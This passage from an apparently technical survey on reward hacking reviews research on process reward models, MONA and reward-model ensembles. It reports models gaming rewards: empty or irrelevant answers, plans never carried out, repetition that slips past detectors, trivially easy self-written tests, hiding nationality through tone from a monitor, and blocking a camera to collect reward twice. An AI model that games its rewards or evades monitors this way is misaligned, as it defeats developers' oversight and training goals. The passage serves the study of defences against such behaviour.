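Gao, Xu and colleagues propose two changes to the scores. *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $p_k$ and caps the result at zero:

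$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

With a threshold of $\eta = 0.8$, the scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and −0.5 become 0, 0, 0 and −1.3. Extra steps that score above the threshold then add nothing to the total, and steps below it reduce the total.

*Delta* pays the difference between neighbouring scores. For a solution with $K$ steps,

$$r_k = p_k - p_{k+1} \;\text{ for } k < K-1, \qquad r_{K-1} = p_{K-1}, \qquad r_K = 0$$

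Adding these rewards from step $k$ onwards without discounting gives

$$(p_k - p_{k+1}) + (p_{k+1} - p_{k+2}) + \dots + (p_{K-2} - p_{K-1}) + p_{K-1} = p_k$$

Every score after $p_k$ cancels, much as in potential-based shaping. The process reward for a whole solution is therefore $p_1$, however many steps it contains. In the four-step example, the rewards are 0, 0, 0.9 and 0, which add up to 0.9, and repeating the second step a hundred times would not change the total.

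With Delta, each step before the last receives credit for its own score and the success reward, but no longer for the scores of later steps. The last step receives only the success reward, so an extra step with a score of 0.9 still receives more credit than finishing at the same point. This leaves some incentive to prolong a solution, although it did not cause a collapse in the experiments.

The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set, first when the model always chose the most probable token and then when it sampled tokens at random.

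| Reward in training | Most probable token | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Success only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Success and step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Success and normalised step scores, after five passes | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| Success and clipped scores | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Success and differences | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Success, clipping and differences | 31.4 | 28.2 |

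Both changes prevented the collapse, but the PRM then added little to the success reward. Across six models, using Clip and Delta together raised sampled accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points over the success reward alone.

Dividing by the number of steps is a more obvious remedy, but models can exploit it in other ways. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that split simple operations into many small steps when the reward included the average step score, because this raised the proportion of correct steps. When the method instead divided each step's reward by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into a single step.

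### Replacing the sum with the minimum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) identifies the summed return as the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models (PRMs). In reward hacking, a model earns high rewards through behaviour its designers do not want. At the time, few developers had trained successfully on process rewards, and DeepSeek had listed them among its unsuccessful attempts.

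Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the lowest score from the current step onwards. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score in an $n$-step solution, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w\end{cases}$$

Steps after the worst one receive no credit because they do not affect the solution's minimum.

Cheng and colleagues implement this without changing the code that adds up rewards. They first transform the scores:

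$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fractions are weights that add up to 1, with the largest weight on the lowest score. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the lowest score stays the same and every other score becomes zero, so the undiscounted sum equals the lowest score. At $T = 0.1$, the setting in the main experiments, the transformed scores in the four-step example add up to −0.50. At $T = 1$ they add up to +0.10, so the failed solution would still have a positive return.

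The two returns differ on a real solution from the paper, which has three planning steps followed by six solving steps, some of them wrong. Summation gives the planning steps positive returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and all the solving steps negative ones. Training on these returns encourages the model to plan and discourages it from solving. With the transformed scores, all nine returns are negative, and the first wrong step has the lowest.

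Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, then trained three base models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. In one condition, the PRM supplied the only reward. In another, they added a verifiable reward for a tenth of the problems. This reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. A third condition used verifiable rewards for every problem and no PRM. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, using the best saved version from each run.

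| Base model | Before training | Verifiable rewards only | PURE, process rewards only | PURE with 10% verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed scores collapsed at step 25, with or without verifiable rewards. By step 80, average accuracy was about 30, well below the untrained model's. Runs that used the minimum score instead of the sum stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same accuracy as runs with verifiable rewards in about 30 per cent as many steps.

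Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score of 53.3 depends heavily on AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems. Adding verifiable rewards raised the AMC23 score from 60.0 to 82.5, but raised the average over the other four benchmarks only from 45.4 to 46.0.

### How models exploited the PRM

Cheng and colleagues describe three forms of hacking. When the step rewards were summed, the model wrote plans and never carried them out, as one would expect from the example above.

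Subtracting a baseline at every step caused another problem. Each additional step meant another deduction, so the model learned to write the whole solution as one very long step. Subtracting the baseline at every token instead avoided this.

In the third form, the model gave an empty response or an irrelevant one such as "Happy Birthday." The PRM scores each step without access to later steps, so it cannot penalise a harmless first step when no solution follows. Taking the minimum step score does not help, because a response with one harmless step has no bad step to lower its score. This form appeared in every PURE run that used process rewards alone, and in Qwen2.5-Math-7B it began at training step 270. Adding verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems prevented it in the main experiments.

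Verifiable rewards did not prevent every failure. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 365. The answer checker had begun to accept long, repetitive responses that ended in the right answer, and within five updates the model had learned to repeat itself. Giving no reward to responses that a detector flagged as repetitive barely helped, because the model found forms of repetition that the detector missed.

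### Does summation cause the collapse?

The collapse at step 25 shows that summed scores failed in this set-up. But replacing the sum with the minimum changes other properties of the reward, and any of them could explain the difference.

One possible explanation is scale, since the sum grows with the number of steps, while the transformed total always stays between the lowest and highest step score. Summed process rewards can therefore produce larger updates and outweigh both the KL penalty and the verifiable reward, which is at most 1. Dividing the sum by a constant would test this explanation.

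Another possible cause of collapse is the reward for each extra step. Gao, Xu and colleagues' Clip runs still summed the rewards from every step but prevented any step from earning a positive process reward. Training stayed stable, so summation alone was not enough to cause a collapse, at least when a success reward was also present.

The baseline may matter too. Cheng and colleagues divide it by the maximum response length, 8,192 tokens, instead of the actual length. For responses of about 800 tokens, subtracting the baseline therefore removes only about a tenth of the average return. If the summed runs used the same baseline and most step scores were positive, nearly every response would have looked better than average.

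Cheng and colleagues' temperature test suggests that an exact minimum is not essential. With Qwen2.5-7B and some verifiable rewards, average accuracy was 42.8 at $T = 0.01$, 45.6 at $T = 0.1$ and 42.8 at $T = 1$, compared with 38.6 for the untrained model. Accuracy was therefore the same at $T = 0.01$, the setting closest to a true minimum, as at $T = 1$, which is closer to an average than to a minimum.

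A comparison by Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, suggests the same conclusion. Adding the plain average of the step scores to the outcome reward gave 71.0 per cent on MATH with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 71.4 per cent for PURE and 69.8 per cent for GRPO with the outcome reward alone. On some harder competition problems the plain average did worse than PURE, so the choice of return may still matter.

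Ding and colleagues also found that training collapsed when rewards were not summed across steps. They trained on process rewards alone and credited each part of a solution only with its own score relative to a fixed average. Responses became shorter and eventually turned into meaningless strings. Their explanation is that below-average scores early in a solution make the model less likely to write those parts, and a good score later cannot make up for this.

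The main PURE runs also used RLOO, which has no critic, so the collapse did not come from bootstrapping or value-estimation error. The experiment is instead evidence about how a return combines learned rewards. When Cheng and colleagues combined PURE with a learned critic, training was slightly slower but about as stable.

### A replication with other reward models

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used PURE's code and the same three base models, and ran each condition three times. They trained one PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and another, uPRM, without human labels, using a language model's probabilities that each step was right or wrong.

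Taking the minimum did not prevent collapse in the runs that used the PRM trained on human labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 steps, far sooner than in the original experiment. The models learned to give empty or nearly empty responses, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. Adding verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems did not prevent this in any of the three base models, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed earlier with them than without.

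The replication built its PRMs from a different and larger language model than PURE did, and it used twice PURE's learning rate when training on process rewards alone. The learning rate does not explain the failures with added verifiable rewards, because both studies used the same rate in that setting.

With uPRM as the only reward, both Qwen2.5-Math models completed training without signs of hacking. The larger one scored 82.9 per cent on the MATH-500 benchmark, against 80.1 per cent with verifiable rewards. However, Qwen2.5-7B eventually exploited uPRM by writing one correct opening step and stopping. When asked to solve $|2n - 7| = 3$, it wrote down the two cases and ended the response, which earned a score of 0.99.

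Gadetsky and colleagues then trained a third PRM with the same supervised procedure as the first, but on labels from uPRM. The empty responses disappeared, and Qwen2.5-7B instead wrote its full solution as a single step. The return formula had not changed, so the labels largely determined how the model exploited the reward.

### Step rewards designed to be added up

Some methods learn step rewards whose sum has a meaning. PRIME, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes, trains a second language model $\pi_\phi$ alongside the policy and rewards each token by a log-ratio like the one in DPO. With $\pi_0$ as a fixed reference model, these rewards add up to

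$$\sum_t \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Training fits this total to whether the final answer is correct. An extra token can have a positive or negative reward, so longer responses do not automatically have a higher total.

PRIME trained successfully with the ordinary summed return. In Cheng and colleagues' own evaluation, a PRIME model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.9, close to the 49.3 for PURE with process rewards alone. PRIME relies on known answers throughout training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the return. Still, it shows that summing learned rewards can work when the reward model has learned what the sum should be.

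*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the same idea to agents that act over many steps, fitting the summed rewards to comparisons between whole trajectories. The sum can be correct even when the rewards for individual steps are wrong. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) criticises methods of this kind for training a model on complete sequences and then using it to score partial ones.

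Surveys have repeated PURE's explanation without these qualifications. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, attributes the problem to a structural bias in summation, which lets a few high-scoring steps compensate for wrong ones.

Process rewards can also help early in training and do harm later. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent received both process and outcome rewards. After update 30 the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, because the agent went on gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a result. Lowering the process reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. The final average score was 0.568, barely above the 0.559 from outcome rewards alone.

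### Stopping later rewards from reaching earlier steps

Delta stops the PRM's later scores from reaching earlier steps, but it still passes back the success reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, block all later reward. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In place of the expected return, a MONA agent maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be later. This is equivalent to setting $\gamma = 0$, so no Bellman backup takes place. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only plans whose individual steps look useful to the overseer.

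MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence states or rewards beyond the current step, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them.

They tested this in three environments, giving ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA exactly the same rewards.

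- *Test-driven development.* A language model writes tests for a programming problem and then code that must pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are valid, but not on how much they cover. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, then code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
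- *Loan applications.* A language model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality and then decides from the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to convey it through tone, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.
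- *Camera Dropbox.* An agent in a gridworld should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees this happen, so an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice.

The camera environment shows the role of the backup most directly, because the agent learned by value iteration and each sweep extended its horizon by one step. The agent pushed in one box when its horizon was short and blocked the camera when its horizon was longer. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but even with large noise it performed well without hacking at some horizons.

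These experiments isolate the effect of carrying reward back to earlier steps better than the PURE comparison does, because the rewards were identical and only how far back they were carried differed. But none of the experiments used a reward model trained on human comparisons. They show that carrying a faulty reward backwards can teach an agent to set up the conditions that trigger it, but not how often this happens with ordinary learned rewards.

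### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent cannot learn a good strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Almost by definition, MONA also earns less measured reward than ordinary training. The researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they considered easier to detect and fix.

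How much performance MONA loses depends on the quality of the approval. If the approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, MONA performs at least as well as the expert. If it equals the value under an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. But an overseer who could estimate values that accurately would already have solved most of the problem.

The approval also must not depend on what happens after the action. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summary, and the hacking returned. PRM labels based on sampled completions also depend on outcomes, so combining such a PRM with short-sighted training would not give MONA's protection.

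MONA also does not prevent hacking within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with approval from a learned model. In the PPO training data released from the original experiment, ordinary agents exploited the camera in 91.5 per cent of cases. MONA agents with exact approval never did, and 99.9 per cent of them behaved as intended. Heath replaced the exact approval with classifiers trained to predict intended behaviour and hacking. The best resulting agent also never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to exploit it.

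## Trials of reward ensembles

Training finds responses that a reward model overrates. If developers train several reward models for the same task, a response that one model overrates may get an ordinary score from the others. Unlike twin critics, such an ensemble can reduce the reward error itself, provided its members make different errors.

### Three ways to combine the scores

The usual recipe copies one pretrained language model several times, gives each copy a new scoring layer and trains every copy on the same comparisons. The copies differ only through their random seeds, which set the scoring layer's initial weights and the order of the data. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues compare three rules for turning the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ into one reward:

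$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - c\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

The third rule subtracts a multiple $c$ of the variance, so it lowers the reward for responses on which the models disagree.

Suppose eight of ten models score a response at 1 and the other two at −1. The mean is 0.6, the worst case is −1, and the variance rule with $c = 0.5$ gives $0.6 - 0.5 \times 0.64 = 0.28$. Using the worst case avoids overrating a response as long as at least one model does not overrate it. But it also underrates a good response if even one model scores it too low.

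Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary that shifts probability towards the lower scores and pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence for doing so. The resulting reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big)$$

The exact formula approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the worst case as $\beta$ shrinks. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the variance rule with $c = 1/(2\beta)$. For other distributions, the variance rule can be too harsh. In the example with ten models, $\beta = 0.1$ gives $c = 5$ and a penalised score of −2.6, which is lower than any member's score, while the exact formula gives −0.84. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models, with a typical relative error of about 71 per cent for five members.

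Taking the lowest score in the ensemble also requires the members to agree on where zero lies for each prompt, which comparison data does not determine. If one member scores every answer to a prompt 3 points lower than the others do, its score will probably always be the minimum, and the ensemble will behave like that member alone on that prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls their average towards zero.

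### Ensembles trained on noisy labels

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with open models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxy reward models 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. They trained ensembles of five reward models on responses to 46,000 prompts. They also ran a version in which they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, because human annotators often disagree.

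The best-of-n trials used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. With the 44-million-parameter models, ensembles raised the final gold score above that of the average single model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The gold score did not decline under the worst-case or variance rule, but it did decline under the mean when the labels were noisy.

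Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 stopped it with little loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and its policy ended with a clearly lower gold score.

The choice of rule also mattered more for PPO than for best-of-n. With the largest reward models and noisy labels, best-of-n beat single reward models on 72.3 per cent of prompts using the mean and 73.8 per cent using the variance rule. Under PPO, the mean won on 56.2 per cent and the variance rule on 63.1 per cent. With the smallest reward models, PPO using the mean won on 50.8 per cent of prompts, compared with 57.9 per cent for the worst case and 59.0 per cent for the variance rule.

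Measurements of disagreement during PPO suggest why. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean, but by only about 20 per cent under the variance rule. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which a policy that maximises the mean of strongly disagreeing members soon finds responses that some of them, but not all, score too highly.

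These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Coste and colleagues chose each method's KL penalty using the method's final gold score, which a developer cannot see. Random label flips also leave out consistent human biases, which every ensemble member could learn.

### Varying the pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preference data to find out whether the members should differ in their pretraining or only in their fine-tuning. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A *fine-tuning ensemble* contains five models that share a pretraining run, while the members of a *pretraining ensemble* come from five separate runs.

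The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but differed much more on the responses that optimisation selected. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries of Reddit posts, it scored the summaries it picked at 2.88 on average. Other models from the same pretraining run scored those summaries at 2.63, and models from different runs scored them at 2.35. Two models from different runs chose the same summary 26 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for two from the same run.

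A fine-tuning ensemble misses errors that its members inherit from the pretrained model they share. In the best-of-64 test, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the starting policy's in 85.3 per cent of cases when a single model made the choice. When ensembles chose by their members' mean score, the figure was 87.3 per cent for a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0 per cent for a pretraining ensemble. The worst-case rule, which uses the lowest score instead, did slightly worse with the pretraining ensemble, at 88.3 per cent. Hahami and colleagues point out that this rule discards all the other scores, which is wasteful when the members are few or closely related.

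The table shows the larger model's score for summaries after PPO training, again using the mean. In each cell, the first number comes from a KL penalty of 0.03 and the second from a weaker penalty of 0.01, which lets the policy optimise harder. A drop from the first number to the second indicates over-optimisation.

| Size of reward models | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
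|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46, −1.78 | −0.46, −1.31 | −0.34, −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51, 1.43 | 1.66, 1.56 | 1.85, 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.59, 1.73 | 2.09, 2.36 | 2.00, 2.37 |

At the smallest size, no ensemble prevented the decline. At the middle size, only the pretraining ensemble kept improving under the weaker penalty, and at the largest, the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well. The larger model used as the judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share some of their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge, they saw more reward hacking after PPO.

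Some exploits earned high rewards from every member of the ensemble. An assistant trained for helpfulness wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries trained on human preferences doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers, so they contained fewer details that could be wrong. Training against the ensemble of separately pretrained reward models produced all these changes, as did training against its individual members. Far from the training data, the reward models all extrapolated in the same direction, so there was little disagreement to penalise.

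### What disagreement cannot reveal

Recent theory puts a figure on the damage from shared errors. Suppose each of $k$ reward models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$. As Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out, the error of the mean has variance

$$v = \sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}$$

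Averaging $k$ reward models whose errors have equal variance and pairwise correlation $\rho$ reduces the error variance as much as averaging $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ models with independent errors. At $\rho = 0.5$, five models are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and an ensemble of any size is equivalent to at most 2.

Afrin and Shihab then consider a search that picks the highest-scoring of $n$ responses. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, and leaving aside any offset that is the same for every response to the prompt, the chosen response is overrated on average by at most

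$$\sqrt{2v\log n}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 100$, this limit is 3.03 for a single model, 1.36 for five independent models and 2.35 for five with correlation $\rho = 0.5$. Infinitely many models with that correlation would lower the limit only to 2.15. Increasing the number of responses from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the limit by only about 1.4.

They also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Suppose all five members overrate padded answers by 2 points. The same scores would be correct if padding really were worth 2 points more. The variance is the same in both cases, so no penalty on disagreement can distinguish them.

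An outside judge could reveal errors that all members of an ensemble share, but the judge also makes random errors of its own. Subtracting its score from each member's score adds the same noise to every difference, and that noise looks like an error the members share. Afrin and Shihab show that using two judges with unrelated errors removes this artefact. They suggest pairing judges that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a language model.

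*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) reaches a matching conclusion for policies trained with a KL penalty. As the number of reward models $k$ in an ensemble grows, the true reward of a policy trained on the ensemble's mean converges to that of a policy trained on the average of all reward models the training procedure could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. A larger ensemble therefore does not remove any bias shared by that overall average.

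### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

An ensemble of five reward models takes five times the memory of one and five evaluations of every response, and pretraining each member separately takes far more compute. Several methods try to avoid this overhead. Low-rank adapters are small sets of extra weights on a shared network, so each member adds little memory, though every response still needs a pass through each adapter. Averaging the members' weights produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than one model. Hahami and colleagues note that averaging improves robustness but loses the signal given by disagreement between members.

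Pessimism can also be built into the reward model. Hahami and colleagues describe one approach that fine-tunes a reward model to give pessimistic scores, and another that learns a distribution of rewards for each response and trains the policy on its lower quantiles. For best-of-n sampling, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps a single reward model and subtracts a multiple of a separate uncertainty estimate from each response's score, then selects the response with the highest result. The estimate is designed to be large for out-of-distribution responses.

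Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, obtain such an estimate from the reward model's last layer. Let $e(x,y)$ be the vector of activations there, which a final set of weights turns into a score. The uncertainty is

$$U(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1} e(x,y)}, \qquad M = \eta I + \sum_{\text{training responses}} e\,e^\top$$

where $b$ and $\eta$ are constants. The matrix $M$ records which directions the training data covered. In two dimensions with $b = \eta = 1$, suppose 99 training responses have the vector $(1, 0)$ and none points the other way. A new response at $(1, 0)$ then has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one at $(0, 1)$ has an uncertainty of 1.

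Their training method, AdvPO, finds the final-layer weights within a confidence region that make the policy's *average* reward lowest, and trains the policy against those weights rather than penalising each response separately. It measures this reward relative to a set of reference responses, such as good human-written answers, to avoid excessive pessimism.

The table shows how often responses from AdvPO won, tied and lost against those from other methods, as judged by GPT-4 and people together. The main reward model had 7 billion parameters.

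| Opponent | Dialogue (%) | Summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0, 49.0, 20.0 | 75, 7, 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5, 39.5, 25.0 | 55, 6, 39 |
| Last-layer uncertainty, penalty on each response | 36.0, 39.5, 24.5 | 67, 3, 30 |
| Ensemble of five low-rank adapters | 65.5, 15.5, 19.0 | 84, 0, 16 |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 43.0, 26.5, 30.5 | 77, 3, 20 |
| Ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models | 29.3, 48.8, 21.9 | 60, 7, 33 |
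| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5, 33.0, 30.5 | 74, 9, 17 |

AdvPO won more often than it lost against every alternative, including an ensemble with three times as many parameters. But on summaries, it beat a version of itself without reference responses by almost as much as it beat ordinary PPO. Much of the gain on that task therefore seems to come from the references.

In a separate test with a gold model, the uncertainty estimate tended to rise as the gap between proxy and gold rewards widened. Disagreement among three smaller reward models followed that gap much less closely, and on summaries the two were slightly negatively correlated.

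### Discounting uncertain rewards

In Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, the agent multiplies what it expects to gain by a reliability weight instead of subtracting a penalty:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{1}{1 + c\,(\tfrac12\sigma_m + \tfrac12\sigma_h)}$$

Here $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among five value estimates, and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among three simulated annotators. The method therefore combines uncertainty about values and rewards.

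In a six-by-six gridworld, a trap gave an observed reward of 4 but was harmful under the true reward, while the goal gave 10. Late in training, ordinary Q-learning visited the trap 16.2 times per episode, while the agent that discounted for uncertainty almost never did. Using only the value disagreement left 4 visits per episode, and using only the annotators left 9. Estimating both kinds of uncertainty without discounting left 13.5, so the discount accounted for most of the reduction. In a larger grid with three traps, the discounting agent made 93.6 per cent fewer trap visits than a DQN agent.

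Singha designed one annotator to give highly variable scores at the traps, so $\sigma_h$ was large exactly where the reward was wrong. A trap that all the annotators scored equally highly would test the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found. The agent also still did the task poorly when it avoided the trap, as its average true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0 but stayed negative. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true return, but the average returns in the same table, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

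On Walker2d, ordinary agents reached returns of about 350, while the discounting agent stayed near 110. Singha treats 110 as the level of stable walking, based on a reference policy trained with a penalty on jerky movement, and interprets the higher returns as exploitation of the simulator. The discounting agent may instead have been overcautious, and the returns alone are not enough to rule that out.

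A multiplicative discount also has the wrong effect on negative rewards. With a weight of one half, an uncertain reward of 10 falls to 5, but an uncertain reward of −10 rises to −5. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty lowers the reward in both cases.

### Doubt before or after the sum

When a reward model scores every step, developers can apply pessimism to each reward or to the total. Let $r_{i,t}$ be model $i$'s reward at step $t$ of a trajectory. The two worst-case rules are

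$$L_{\text{before}} = \sum_t \gamma^t \min_i r_{i,t}, \qquad L_{\text{after}} = \min_i \sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}$$

The first can never exceed the second. Take any model $j$. At every step, $\min_i r_{i,t} \le r_{j,t}$. Multiplying by $\gamma^t$, which is not negative, and adding up the steps gives

$$L_{\text{before}} \le \sum_t \gamma^t r_{j,t}$$

This holds for every $j$, including the one with the lowest total, so $L_{\text{before}} \le L_{\text{after}}$. The two are equal if one model gives the lowest score at every step.

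Suppose two reward models score the same ten steps, and the rewards are summed without discounting. One model gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the other gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The minimum at every step is 0, so a pessimistic estimate that takes the minimum before summing is 0. Each model's total is 5, so an estimate that takes the minimum after summing is 5.

The more sensible value depends on how the models are wrong. If one model is right at every step but nobody knows which, the true return is 5, and the value of 0 comes from a reward function that matches neither model. If each model is wrong at different steps, the true return could be 0.

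Taking the minimum across reward models at each step, before summing, can prevent a failure that taking the minimum of their total returns would allow. In the earlier loop example, finishing the task earned 10 and looping had a true value of 0. Suppose the loop now takes two steps. Model A scores them 0.3 and 0, while model B scores them 0 and 0.3. At $\gamma = 0.99$, looping forever has a return of 15.1 under A and 14.9 under B. The lower return still exceeds 10, so the system loops. Taking the minimum at each step instead gives both steps a reward of 0, so the system finishes the task.

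This protection lowers value estimates more over longer horizons, since lowering each reward by $u$ lowers the total by up to $u/(1-\gamma)$. Much of this reduction can be unnecessary when errors are independent across steps. Suppose five models have normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, independent across models and steps. The minimum of their rewards at one step is $1.16\sigma$ too low on average, which adds up to $116\sigma$ over 100 undiscounted steps. The error in each model's total has a standard deviation of only $10\sigma$, so the minimum of the five totals is too low by about $11.6\sigma$ on average.

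Subtracting a penalty for the models' disagreement at each step, rather than once for the whole route, can change which route the system takes. Suppose a route of 50 steps is worth 10 and a route of 5 steps is worth 6, and the models' scores for each step have a standard deviation of 0.1 and vary independently across steps. Subtracting one standard deviation per step leaves 5 for the long route and 5.5 for the short one, so the system takes the worse route. Subtracting one standard deviation of the total leaves about 9.3 and 5.8, so it takes the better one.

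The variance rule does not satisfy the same inequality. The table compares the rules over ten steps, first with the two alternating models and then with one model that always scores 1 and another that always scores 0. Each cell gives two results, one from applying the rule before the sum and one from applying it after.

| Rule | Models alternate | One model always higher |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
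| Worst case | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | 2.5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 3.75, 5 | 3.75, −7.5 |

Variance grows with the square of a persistent difference between the models, so penalising it after summing the rewards can push the result below both models' totals. A value of $c$ tuned on single steps therefore cannot simply be reused for returns.

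Pessimism before the sum needs only one critic, trained on the combined reward. Applying it afterwards requires a separate value estimate for each reward model, with the minimum taken only once. If every critic instead uses the lowest of the critics' next-step values in its target, the pessimism returns to each step, because

$$\min_i\,(r_i + \gamma m) = \min_i r_i + \gamma m$$

where $m$ is that shared lowest value.

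The trials by Coste, Eisenstein, Zhang and their colleagues cannot show which placement works better over many steps, because their reward models scored only finished responses. Zhang and colleagues study a similar choice across responses, and prove that taking one worst case for the policy's average reward is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately, for much the same reason that $L_{\text{before}} \le L_{\text{after}}$. Their method, AdvPO, also outperformed the version that penalised each response, but it had the further advantage of using reference responses.

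Singha uses both placements in the same paper. The action-selection rule discounts values after the backup has summed the rewards, while the convergence proof discounts each reward before the backup. The proof also treats the weight as fixed, although $\sigma_m$ comes from value estimates that change during training. The ablation varies the sources of uncertainty but not the placement, so it does not show which placement prevented the trap visits.

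## Trials of conservative objectives

Reward ensembles lower the scores of responses on which several reward models disagree. Other defences keep a single reward model and change the targets that the critic or the policy learns from. Most either limit how far the policy can move or prepare it for errors in the scores. Unlike the rest, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) alters the Bellman backup.

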